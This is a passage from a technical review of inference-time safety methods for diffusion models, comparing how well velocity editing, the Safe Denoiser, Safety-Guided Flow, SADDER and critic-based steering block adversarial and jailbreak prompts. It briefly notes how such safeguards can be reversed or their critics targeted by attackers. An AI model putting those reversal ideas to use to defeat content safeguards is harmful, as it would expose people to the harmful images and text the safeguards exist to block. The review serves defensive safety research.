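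Choi and Yoon's method adds a correction at every step, as do the methods they contrast it with. It differs mainly in how it distributes the corrections. The factor t/(1 − t) is infinite at the start, when t is 1, so they cap it. With the cap they chose for a four-step model and evenly spaced steps, the factor would be about 17 at the first step, 2.9 at the second and 0.3 at the last, so most of the correction comes at the first step. Skipping the correction at that step on an eight-step FLUX model raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts from 26.6% to 58.2%.

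The tests used FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and a MeanFlow model, distilled from it, with four. On the MeanFlow model, the attack success rate fell from 70.9% to 15.2% on Ring-A-Bell and from 41.7% to 7.5% on MMA-Diffusion. Violence was harder to remove, and its rate fell only from 80.8% to 49.6%. FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions hardly changed.

Ordinary images change little partly because a filter applies the edit only if the prompt resembles a list of unsafe words. With the filter, an ordinary prompt took 0.96 seconds on the FLUX model, about the same as with no safety method, while an edited image took 2.16 seconds. Turning the filter off worsened FID only slightly, from 62.07 to 63.63. That loss in quality might be worth accepting, because such a filter could miss the many I2P prompts that look harmless.

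### Signed Rectified Flow

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, change what a negative condition means mathematically. The NOT operator divides by the probability of the unwanted concept, which never quite rules anything out. Liao and colleagues subtract instead:

target = (1 + α) · p⁺(x) − α · p⁻(x)

Here p⁺ is the distribution to follow and p⁻ the one to avoid. The target is negative wherever the ratio r = p⁻/p⁺ exceeds (1 + α)/α, so it isn't a true probability distribution. But the velocity formula for mixing two distributions still works with a negative weight, and it gives

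v = v⁺ + λ(v⁺ − v⁻), where λ = αr / (1 + α − αr)

This is ordinary negative guidance with a strength that depends on the current image. If α is 1, the strength is 0.05 when r is 0.1, 1 when r is 1, and 9 when r is 1.8. It grows without bound as r approaches 2, which creates a barrier. Liao and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, almost no path that starts from noise crosses into the negative region. The earlier subtraction methods don't offer a result this strong, but an unwanted image can still appear if p⁺ also makes it fairly probable.

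The proof holds for exact velocities, exact ratios and continuous motion. A real sampler estimates the ratio, caps the strength and moves in finite steps, so it could jump over the barrier. That risk is presumably greatest with only four steps. Liao and colleagues used 16 to 64 network evaluations in their image-quality tests but do not give a step count for their safety test.

The safety test used two small add-ons for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one trained to produce safe images from unsafe prompts and one trained to produce unsafe images. Combining them lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 15.19% to 6.33%. Those rates match 12 and 5 prompts out of 79, which is how many nudity prompts Choi and Yoon used from the same benchmark, so the evidence is thin. The method also requires a developer to build a model that produces harmful content, which would be risky to release with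 open weights.

Another of their experiments supports using explicit negative examples. They trained a route planner only on paths that avoided a maze's walls, and it still planned some routes through the walls. Adding the wall interiors as a negative distribution stopped this. Likewise, leaving harmful images out of the training data may not be enough to stop a model from producing them.

### Which older results carry over

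Choi and Yoon also ran several existing safety methods on their two few-step models. The table gives attack success rates for nudity.

| Method | FLUX, 8 steps: Ring-A-Bell | FLUX, 8 steps: MMA-Diffusion | MeanFlow, 4 steps: Ring-A-Bell | MeanFlow, 4 steps: MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 64.6% | 66.5% | 70.9% | 41.7% |
| SAFREE | 64.6% | 66.2% | 57.0% | 34.0% |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 65.8% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 40.3% |
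| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| ESD (changes the weights) | 59.5% | 37.0% | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1% | 18.5% | 57.0% | 33.1% |
| Velocity editing | 26.6% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% |

SAFREE cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks from 94.9% to 61.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it made almost no difference on FLUX. The text encoder is probably part of the reason. SAFREE was designed for the CLIP encoder, while FLUX relies mainly on T5, a language model. T5 spreads a harmful meaning across the whole embedding, which makes that meaning harder to project out.

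Choi and Yoon found that the methods that correct the sample gradually tended to improve with more steps. Safety-Guided Flow, which pushes samples away from stored unsafe examples, also adds noise after each correction, and a short run has no later steps to remove it. Differential Vector Erasure, which steers towards a harmless alternative such as "dressed", performed well with eight steps but poorly with four.

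The winning method's developers ran these comparisons, adapting the rival methods themselves and choosing settings that preserved image quality. Stronger settings might have blocked more attacks but degraded the images more. On the FLUX model, velocity editing beat Differential Vector Erasure by only two prompts on Ring-A-Bell.

This literature reports no few-step equivalent for several of the best older results. Choi and colleagues demonstrated Concept Removal Guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3, and *Decoupled Safety Control* still uses version 1.4 for its main benchmark. Choi and Yoon's comparison also omits Safe Latent Diffusion and Dynamic Negative Guidance. Velocity editing has the best few-step safety figures so far, but they cover only nudity and violence on the FLUX family.

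Distillation can also change a model's safety before anyone adds a safeguard. In the table's first row, the MeanFlow student is more vulnerable than its FLUX teacher to one set of attacks and less vulnerable to the other. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) compares students with teachers and counts a prompt as unsafe if any of five images is unsafe. This stricter count affects the comparison because distilled models may produce less varied images. If each image had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, 41% of prompts would fail, but a student with the same chance per image that generated nearly the same image five times would fail on closer to 10%.

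## The Safe Denoiser: steering away from unwanted examples

Most of the methods so far describe harm in words, so they can fail when a prompt leads to a harmful image without naming anything harmful. The Safe Denoiser, by Kim and colleagues, instead uses a set of example images to avoid, called the negation set, and pushes each sample away from the examples it most resembles. The method is based on an exact theorem, but the working version approximates nearly every term.

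### The theorem

The denoiser D averages the clean images that could have led to the noisy image xₜ. Suppose we could sort those candidates into safe and unsafe ones, with averages D_safe and D_unsafe. If q is the probability that xₜ came from an unsafe image, then

D = (1 − q) · D_safe + q · D_unsafe

Solving for D_safe gives Kim and colleagues' theorem:

D_safe = D + q/(1 − q) · (D − D_unsafe)

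The safe denoiser is D_safe = D + w(D − D_unsafe), where D is the ordinary denoiser, D_unsafe is the unsafe denoiser, and w is the odds that the noisy image came from an unsafe image. A sampler that followed D_safe exactly would draw from the model's distribution with every unsafe image removed and the relative probabilities of the safe images unchanged. The NOT operator, by contrast, only makes unsafe images less likely.

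Dynamic Negative Guidance uses the same odds, and at a strength of 1 its formula is the Safe Denoiser's, written for scores instead of denoisers. Dynamic Negative Guidance gets the unsafe prediction from a second network or a negative prompt, while the Safe Denoiser computes it from stored examples.

### A two-point example

Let an image be a single number, and suppose the model can produce only two images, a safe one at −1 and an unsafe one at 1, equally often. With αₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6, a noisy value of about 0.25 is three times as likely to have come from the unsafe image. So q is 0.75, the odds are 3, and the ordinary denoiser gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The theorem corrects this to

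0.5 + 3 × (0.5 − 1) = −1

which is exactly the safe image.

The result depends on getting the weight right. Half the correct weight gives −0.25, still partway to the unsafe image, and double the weight gives −2.5, far from anything the model can produce. The weight also has to change with the noisy value. At a noisy value of −0.25, the ordinary denoiser gives −0.5 and the odds are one third, so the theorem again gives −1, but keeping the weight at 3 would give −5. In two dimensions, Kim and colleagues found that half the correct weight still left some samples in the unsafe region, while double the weight made the sampler avoid nearby safe areas too.

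### What the working method changes

The ordinary denoiser comes from the trained network, which is itself only an estimate. For the unsafe denoiser, the sampler uses a weighted average of the N stored images y₁ to y_N:

D_unsafe ≈ Σ wₙyₙ

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to the current sample. The code calculates them from distance, using a bell curve of fixed width. If there are two stored images, one of them one width away and the other two widths away, their weights are 82% and 18%.

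In the nudity tests, the negation set held 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from I2P prompts and that NudeNet had scored above 0.6. Taken literally, a theorem about those images would remove only those images. The bell curve extends the push to similar ones, but someone has to choose its width. Kim and colleagues used 1.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion, 3.15 with SAFREE, and 13.15 when they tried to stop the model from reproducing a photograph it had memorised. Harmful images that don't resemble any example get little or no push.

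The odds are harder to approximate. Computing them would mean comparing the sample with all the safe images in the training data, which can number in the billions. The method therefore keeps only the unsafe side:

weight = η · (average similarity to the stored images)

The constant η replaces the rest of the weight, and Kim and colleagues set it by hand to 0.33 with SAFREE and 0.03 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, point out that such a weight can't distinguish a sample close to the negation set from one close to everything. The weight is also too small for the two-point example, which needed a weight of 3. Kim and colleagues' similarity formula never gives a value above 1, so the weight with SAFREE can't exceed 0.33.

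Finally, the sampler applies the correction only from timestep 1,000 down to 780, or about 11 of the 50 sampling steps, so it doesn't correct images that become unsafe later. In later steps, the average of many unsafe images acts as noise and spoils fine detail. When the method runs alongside a text-based one, it also skips any sample whose similarity falls below a threshold.

After these changes, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the output. In a test on a face generator that takes no prompt, the negation set held 1,000 photographs of women, and the sampler applied the correction at every step. The exact theorem would have brought the share of women among the generated faces close to zero, but it fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%.

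Kim and colleagues had the opposite problem in another test, when they tried to stop an image model from drawing Chihuahuas, one of its 1,000 classes. The share of the model's Chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero, but the share of images it recognised from the other 999 classes also fell, from 76% to 14%. The 14% figure appears only in the paper's appendix. The sampler applied the correction between timesteps 800 and 200 in this test, and this late timing may explain some of the damage.

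### Results on adversarial prompts

The main tests add the Safe Denoiser to Safe Latent Diffusion or to SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding. The table gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It includes a successor method from *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), which used the same prompts and the same 515 images. ESD and RECE change the model's weights.

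| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
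| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |

MMA-Diffusion is the hardest set. The Safe Denoiser alone lowered the rate on it from 96.2% to 63.3%, about as much as SAFREE alone did, and the two together lowered it to 46.9%. The combination probably helps because the methods rely on different signals. MMA-Diffusion's prompts contain little explicit language for a text-based method to detect, but the images they produce still resemble the stored ones.

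Even so, almost half the attacks succeeded. Concept Removal Guidance, which uses no stored images, let through only 16.4% of attacks on the same set in similar tests by Choi and colleagues.

The test sets are also small, with 79 prompts in Ring-A-Bell and 116 in UnlearnDiff. The drop from 12.7% to 5.1% on Ring-A-Bell in the last two rows is a difference of six prompts, and Kim and colleagues report no error bars. They also used NudeNet with the same threshold to choose the negation set and to judge the results, so any kind of nudity that NudeNet tends to miss would be left out of both the set and the scores.

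The effect on ordinary images was small. With SAFREE, FID improved from 25.29 to 22.55, which Kim and colleagues attribute to greater variety, though they caution that people may not notice the difference. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 30.4% (24 of 79 prompts) with no method to 27.8% (22 prompts) with SAFREE and 20.3% (16 prompts) with the Safe Denoiser. FID went from 23.15 to 22.54 and the CLIP score from 31.46 to 31.15.

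The method also adds little time, because comparing a sample with stored images takes some arithmetic but no extra run of the network. On an RTX 4090, it raised the time per image from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds, and from 4.22 to 4.24 seconds when combined with SAFREE. With 3,000 stored images instead of 515, the time was 4.29 seconds.

A broader negation set helped less. For a test on 10,000 prompts covering the seven I2P categories, the researchers stored 3,000 images of all kinds of harm. The average probability that an image was inappropriate, according to the classifier Q16, fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with the Safe Denoiser alone and from 15.3% to 14.4% when they added it to SAFREE. The probability fell most for self-harm, from 31.9% to 20.9% with the Safe Denoiser alone. Adding it to SAFREE raised the probability for illegal activities from 14.4% to 16.1%.

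### What examples can do that words can't

Examples are most useful when nothing in the prompt identifies the problem. Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, and it copied the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt named neither the painter nor the painting. With four versions of *The Scream* as the negation set, the model still drew Barbie but dropped Munch's style. A negative prompt would have worked only if someone had guessed that the model was copying Munch. This is a single demonstration without measurements.

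The drawback is that the operator has to keep a collection of the material the model should avoid. This is only awkward for nudity, but possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries. People who want a model to forget their photographs may also not want its operator to store them.

An attacker could also misuse a negation set. Yusuf, Jiang and Park note that reversing the sign of the correction pulls samples towards the stored examples. They have harmless uses in mind, such as designing biological sequences, but anyone with an open-weight model and its negation set could reverse the safeguard, as is also possible with Safe Latent Diffusion.

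### Sparse Repellency and Safety-Guided Flow

An earlier method, Sparse Repellency, by Kirchhof and colleagues, also pushes samples away from stored images. It draws a ball of radius r around each stored image y. If the denoiser's estimate D falls inside the ball, the sampler adds

(r/‖D − y‖ − 1) · (D − y)

to the estimate, and otherwise it does nothing. If r is 2 and the estimate is 0.5 away from y, the factor is 3, so the estimate moves 1.5 further out and lands exactly on the surface. With several overlapping balls the pushes add up, and they can move the estimate out of one ball and into another.

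In Kim and colleagues' tests, Sparse Repellency damaged images more than the Safe Denoiser did. On the faces, it lowered the share of women slightly further, to 53.1%, but worsened FID from 109.07 to 130.52, while the Safe Denoiser improved it to 96.57. In the Chihuahua test, Sparse Repellency left only 1% of the images from other classes recognisable. Kim and colleagues chose the settings for Sparse Repellency, and such a poor result suggests that the radius was much too large.

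*Safety-Guided Flow* derives this kind of push from one formula. Kim, Kim and Park start from the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two collections of data are, and apply it to the current sample x and the negation set. Apart from a constant, it is

E(x) = −(2/N) · Σ k(x, yₙ), where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

Here k is the similarity between two images, and σ now stands for the width of the bell curve. E is larger the further the sample is from the stored images, so the sampler moves in the direction that increases E fastest:

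∇E = (2/σ²) · Z · (x − Σ wₙyₙ)

Z is the average similarity to the stored images, and the weights wₙ are the same as before. This is the Safe Denoiser's working formula up to a constant factor, with the noisy sample in place of the denoiser's estimate. The hand-tuned version therefore makes sense as a repulsive force, even though it no longer follows from the original theorem. But this derivation doesn't determine which images the sampler produces.

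The link with Sparse Repellency is looser. For a single stored image at distance d, the new push is proportional to d · exp(−d²/2σ²). It is zero at the image, strongest at a distance of σ, and fades beyond that. Sparse Repellency's push is strongest close to the image and falls linearly to zero at distance r. Kim, Kim and Park show that the two pushes can match at one chosen distance, but they differ elsewhere.

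In practice, Safety-Guided Flow also adapts the width to the distances between images. It lowered the attack success rate further than the Safe Denoiser did in every comparison in the table, with little change in FID. With SAFREE, it took 4.32 seconds per image with 515 stored images and 4.70 seconds with 3,200. But it helped little on the few-step models that Choi and Yoon tested.

### A critical time window

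Kim, Kim and Park also try to prove that the push should come early, using control barrier functions, a tool that roboticists use to keep machines away from obstacles. A barrier function h(x) is positive where the sample is safe, negative where it is unsafe, and zero on the boundary. Let time s run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), and let β(s) be the strength of the push. The proof assumes that, near the boundary, the following two conditions hold:

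- The push always moves the sample towards safety, raising h at a rate of at least μ per unit of strength.
- The model's own motion changes h at a rate of at most L(s) · |h|, so it has little effect close to the boundary.

The theorem then states that the sample reaches a safety margin of δ by a deadline s_c if

e^A(0) · h(x₀) + μ · ∫ e^A(u) · β(u) du ≥ δ

where the integral runs from 0 to s_c, and A(u) is the total of L between time u and the deadline. The factor e^A(u) is largest at the start, so an early push counts for more. If L is 2 and the deadline is 0.5, a push at time 0 counts e, or about 2.7, times as much as one at the deadline. The researchers conclude that a sampler with a fixed budget should spend it early and then stop. Safe Latent Diffusion does the opposite, since its warm-up leaves the first steps uncorrected.

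The theorem doesn't hold in general under these assumptions, because they allow the model's own motion to move a safe sample back towards the boundary, so the effect of an early push fades. For example, suppose h starts at 0, the model's motion changes it at a rate of −2h, and a constant push raises it at a rate of 1.164δ. With L = 2, the formula gives a margin of δ at time 0.5, but solving the equation of motion gives only about 0.37δ. The argument for pushing early does hold while a sample is on the unsafe side and the model is moving it further from the boundary.

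The experiments support an early window more directly. Kim, Kim and Park used SAFREE on the three adversarial sets and varied the window's length, first with the same strength at every step and then with the same total push. They also moved a window of fixed length to later steps. In all three trials, the unsafe rate was lowest when the push covered only the first 20% or 40% of the process. Even at the same strength per step, pushing for longer made the results less safe. The theorem doesn't explain this, because in its formula extra pushing can only help.

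Stopping early also preserved image quality. The researchers trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it memorised its training images, then used those images as the negation set. They measured the outputs' similarity to the training images at the 95th percentile to capture the closest copies. Similarity fell from 0.437 to 0.317 when the push lasted throughout and to 0.328 when it stopped early. FID was 41.19 without the method, 43.07 with the full push and 32.44 with the early stop.

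### From images to text

In May 2026, Yusuf, Jiang and Park adapted the theorem to text diffusion models in a method called the Safety-Aware Denoiser. Most of these models start with a fully masked text and reveal its words over many steps. Here the denoiser is a list of word probabilities for each position, and the negation set is a collection of harmful texts.

The sampler needs a new measure of similarity, because the distance between images has no direct equivalent. If αₜ is the chance that a word is still unmasked at timestep t, the probability that a stored text would turn into the current draft is

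αₜ^(matching words) · (1 − αₜ)^(masked words)

and it is zero if any revealed word differs from the stored one. The model is writing its own text, so within a few steps every stored text disagrees with the draft somewhere and all the probabilities are zero. The researchers therefore give mismatched words a small positive score. The comparison still goes position by position, so a harmful phrase that appears one word later than in the stored text hardly counts as a match.

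The Safety-Aware Denoiser also changes how the sampler applies the correction. Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, while the stored texts give them 0.8 and 0.2. With a weight of 2, the theorem's formula gives the first word 0.5 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.1, which is not a valid probability. The method instead applies the same correction to the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the first word about 0.06.

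Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested this on text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to assess the output. The unsafe rate fell from 38.4% to 32.6% on the MDLM model and from 19.8% to 14.8% on the larger LLaDA. Negation sets from other sources gave smaller reductions on both models. The benefit levelled off at 500 to 1,000 stored texts, and 5,000 did slightly worse, perhaps because irrelevant texts dilute the relevant ones.

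The method's effect on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, depended heavily on the attack. On a version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions, one attack's success rate fell from 45.6% to 29.6%, and another's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. The method also reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests made without either attack, from 87.4% to 6.6%. The share of harmful answers stayed at about 4% according to one classifier, but in some of these tests another classifier, Llama Guard, flagged more answers than before. The researchers suspect that Llama Guard was reacting to the change in style. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a real loss of safety without human judges, and they describe the method as "not a safety certificate".

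### SADDER: correcting only the risky words

The Safety-Aware Denoiser applies its correction to every word the model has yet to reveal, including harmless ones. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a more selective version called SADDER. It uses the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes internally for each position in the text. The researchers first average these separately over a set of harmful answers and a set of safe ones. During sampling, SADDER corrects a position only if its hidden state is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one.

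The largest reduction was on UDLM, a model that replaces words with random ones instead of masking them. Its unsafe rate fell from 68.5% to 45.9% with SADDER and to 47.4% with the best setting of the original method. Those two results are too close to tell apart, since repeated runs varied by two or three points. SADDER did better on quality, because its text on harmless prompts was about as similar to human-written continuations as the unmodified model's, and the original method's text was slightly less similar.

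The trade-off was clearer on LLaDA. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text; lower usually means more fluent. On harmless prompts, perplexity was 17.5 with no method, 30.0 with the original correction and 18.4 with SADDER. On harmful prompts, it was 21.1 with no method, 29.3 with the original correction and 42.1 with SADDER. The selective version therefore avoids most of the loss in quality for ordinary users, and the loss falls mainly on the requests where it intervenes.

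SADDER offered little protection against jailbreaks, and the three automatic judges sometimes gave conflicting results. A variant that begins by correcting every word lowered one attack's success rate on a model called Dream from 51.7% to 42.7%, according to the first judge. The second judge's figure also fell, from 64.0% to 55.0%, but the third judge's measure of harm rose slightly, from 66.0% to 69.0%.

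### Drawing several samples and keeping the best

A simpler way to use extra computation is to generate several texts, score each with a separate model, and keep the best-scoring one. The table compares unsafe rates from tests by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues. Duo is another model that uses random replacement. The rows for Duo and UDLM use the settings that the paper highlights.

| Model and prompts | No method | Safety-Aware Denoiser | SADDER | Best of eight |
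|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6% | 32.4% | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 18.6% |
| Duo, RealToxicityPrompts | 51.3% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| UDLM, RealToxicityPrompts | 68.5% | 47.4% | 45.9% | 69.7% |

Keeping the best of eight samples was clearly safer on LLaDA and Duo and hardly affected text quality. On UDLM it didn't help. If each sample had an independent 68.5% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only about 5% of the time. So either the same prompts produced unsafe text nearly every time, or the scoring model couldn't pick out the safe samples.

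Best of eight also runs the network eight times as often, while neither version of the correction needs extra runs. Yusuf, Jiang and Park compared running times for 100 prompts on MDLM. The Safety-Aware Denoiser took 18 minutes and had an unsafe rate of 33%, while best of eight took two hours and had an unsafe rate of 38%. A more elaborate method, which runs eight samples in parallel and replaces the weaker ones along the way, reached 32% but took 8.7 hours. A developer with enough computing power for the extra runs could also apply the correction to each of the eight samples and then choose among them.

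## Safety critics and barrier functions: steering with a separate test of the output

Best-of-eight sampling applies a scoring model only to finished texts. A sampler can also use such a model, called a critic, at every step and follow its gradient towards outputs with better safety scores, as Choi and Yoon's velocity editing does. The critic may be a nudity detector or a general vision-language model. It has its own weights and training data, so it is closer to an independent check than a negative prompt is. Other researchers replace the critic with an exact mathematical constraint and prove that the output satisfies it, but the proof requires a formula for what is allowed.

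### How a critic's gradient reaches the noisy image

Most critics were trained on clean images, so the sampler gives them the denoiser's estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy image xₜ. It then uses the chain rule to work out how to correct xₜ. Suppose raising one value in x̂₀ by 1 lowers the logarithm of the safety score by 2, and raising the matching value in xₜ by 1 raises the value in x̂₀ by 0.5. The gradient for the value in xₜ is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so the sampler lowers that value. Computing the second factor usually requires backpropagating through the whole diffusion network, which takes a lot of memory.

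As with velocity editing, the critic scores only one average image, which can distort the score. Suppose the result is equally likely to be −1, which is safe, or 1, which is unsafe. The correct score is 0.5, but the critic scores the average, 0, which the model would never produce, and its output there could be almost anything. Na and colleagues show that the error is at most L · m, where L is the maximum rate at which the score can change and m is the average distance between the possible clean images and their mean. As the noise falls, m shrinks and the score becomes more reliable.

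Critics can still detect a lot early in sampling. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) averaged critics' scores over 100 prompts and found a clear gap between safe and unsafe prompts in the early steps. In their examples, a celebrity's face was recognisable by step 10 of 50.

A critic can classify images well and still give a bad gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. According to *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), gradients are much more stable when the classifier scores x̂₀ instead of the noisy image, but still less stable than those of a classifier trained on noisy images.

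Noise also magnifies the network's errors. The formula for x̂₀ divides by αₜ, so when αₜ is 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 5 in the estimate. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) calculates how much this effect raises the chance that a gradient points the wrong way. Near pure noise, its formula gives a value about 10,000 times larger for networks that predict noise than for networks that predict the clean image, but only about 4 times larger for networks that predict velocity. A probability can grow that much only if it starts out tiny, so the figure is best read as a warning about early steps with older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

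Following a critic's gradient also resembles a standard attack on classifiers, in which small, calculated changes are made to an image until the classifier mislabels it. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) points out this similarity and proves that guidance with an off-the-shelf critic is more sensitive to misleading gradients. The sampler might therefore raise the safety score without making the picture safer. One remedy is to train the critic on attacked images, which tends to make its gradients match what people see.

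### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

Na and colleagues use the critic to change the prompt's embedding c and leave the noisy image alone. At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image and computes its safety score g. If the image looks unsafe enough, the sampler updates the embedding and uses the new version from then on:

c ← c + ρ · ∇g

The gradient is with respect to c, and ρ sets the strength. By default, the updates skip the first and last few steps. For nudity, g is the negative of NudeNet's total confidence. For violence, it is the negative of the CLIP score between the image and the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror".

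Na and colleagues move the embedding because critics' scores are seldom true probabilities. A critic that gave the square of the correct probability would still rank all images correctly, but the gradient of its logarithm would be twice as large, so direct guidance would push twice as hard. They prove that, for small ρ, changing the embedding acts on the image like an extra guidance term that also depends on the diffusion model's own probabilities. This should keep the image closer to something the model would normally draw. The size of the update still depends on the critic's scale, so ρ needs tuning.

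Their comparison on ordinary captions supports the choice to move the embedding rather than the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 23.22 and a CLIP score of 31.96 without any method. These were 26.90 and 29.97 when the critic moved the image, and 22.00 and 31.14 when it moved the embedding.

The next table gives results for nudity. Similarity compares each image with the one the unprotected model would have made, and has a maximum of 1.

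| Method | Attack success rate | Similarity to original | Seconds per four images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 92% | – | 15.8 | 8.2 GB |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 24% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 13.5 GB |
| SAFREE | 64% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 13.6 GB |
| Embedding guidance, fastest setting | 21% | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45.4 GB |
| Embedding guidance, middle setting | 12% | 0.84 | 30.4 | 45.4 GB |
| Embedding guidance, slowest setting | 8% | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45.4 GB |

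The fastest setting blocked about as many attacks as Safe Latent Diffusion and changed the images much less. Its main drawback is that it uses more than five times as much memory as the unprotected model. Storing numbers at half precision reduced memory use to 22.8 GB and made sampling faster, while providing similar protection.

NudeNet both steered these images and graded them, so some could have passed only because the sampler exploited NudeNet's errors. Na and colleagues therefore graded the images again with a different nudity classifier. The two classifiers sometimes disagreed, but embedding guidance still beat the other methods at similar levels of image preservation.

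The method also worked on newer models. Its strongest setting lowered the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell's 250 violence prompts from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 98% to 20% on LCM, a model that takes only four steps. FID rose by less than 1.5 points on each.

Choi and Yoon, by contrast, found that the same method did almost nothing against nudity on their few-step models. The low number of steps can't fully explain this, given the LCM result. Their tests used a different harm and different models. They also chose settings that preserved image quality, whereas the strongest setting on LCM changed the violent images greatly (a similarity of 0.48).

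A critic can also serve aims that are hard to state in a negative prompt. When Na and colleagues steered against Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o attributed 30% of the images prompted for his style to him, down from 100%. Its accuracy on four other painters fell only from 89% to 85%. These tests used only 20 prompts per painter.

### Modular Energy Steering

Tan and colleagues use general-purpose models as critics, so the operator needs only a list of forbidden concepts. They tried two kinds. The CLIP critic compares the image with 17 words about nudity and with the names of 100 everyday things, such as "apple" and "bed". Its score is the difference between two averages:

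ℓ = log mean(e^(similarity to forbidden words)) − log mean(e^(similarity to everyday words))

The exponentials give most of the weight to the best match, so adding unrelated words to the list weakens the signal much less than it would with an ordinary average. The other critic is InternVL2-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It gets the question "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?", and ℓ is the log of the ratio of its "Yes" probability to its "No" probability.

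After each ordinary denoising step, the sampler does the following:

1. It estimates the clean image and computes ℓ.
2. It converts ℓ into a probability p. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, then p is 0.8.
3. If p is above 0.5, it adds fresh noise and moves the latent by −10 · p · ∇ℓ, which here means a strength of 8.

In the published algorithm, step 1 reuses the noise prediction from the denoising step. The gradient therefore passes through the critic and the image decoder but not the diffusion network, which avoids one of the main computational burdens of critic guidance.

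The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 | 4.01 |
| SAFREE | 40.4% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 25.4% | 23.51 | 5.32 |
| CLIP critic | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 | 6.70 |
| InternVL2 critic | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 | 10.32 |

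These rates are among the lowest for this old model, and they were measured with NudeNet, which was not used in the steering. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Concept Removal Guidance got similar results on MMA-Diffusion without a critic and added much less time. All four prompt sets are older than the method, so nobody wrote them to fool its critics. Na and colleagues warn that attackers could target the critic.

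On newer models, the CLIP critic still blocked most attacks, but ordinary images got worse. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion fell from 63.9% to 13.7%, while FID rose from 29.04 to 56.26, which Tan and colleagues describe as "slightly degraded". On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate fell from 71.9% to 4.2% and FID rose from 25.60 to 35.28. The sampler does not alter an image when p is 0.5 or less, so such large increases in FID suggest that the critic often flagged harmless images.

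Tan and colleagues also noticed that steered images sometimes contain high-frequency texture. They suspect that the correction pushes samples off their normal path. The texture could also be a sign of misleading gradients, since changes that fool classifiers often look like fine noise.

Larger critics weren't reliably better. The InternVL2 critic with 4 billion parameters let through 18.1% of MMA-Diffusion attacks, and the one with 2 billion let through 10.5%. The smallest, with 1 billion, let through 8.6%, but FID was roughly twice as high as with the others. Small differences between critics mean little, though, because the paper reports two rates for its main CLIP critic on this set, 15.5% in the main results and 6.3% in the appendix, without explaining the gap.

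### A permitted region that tightens

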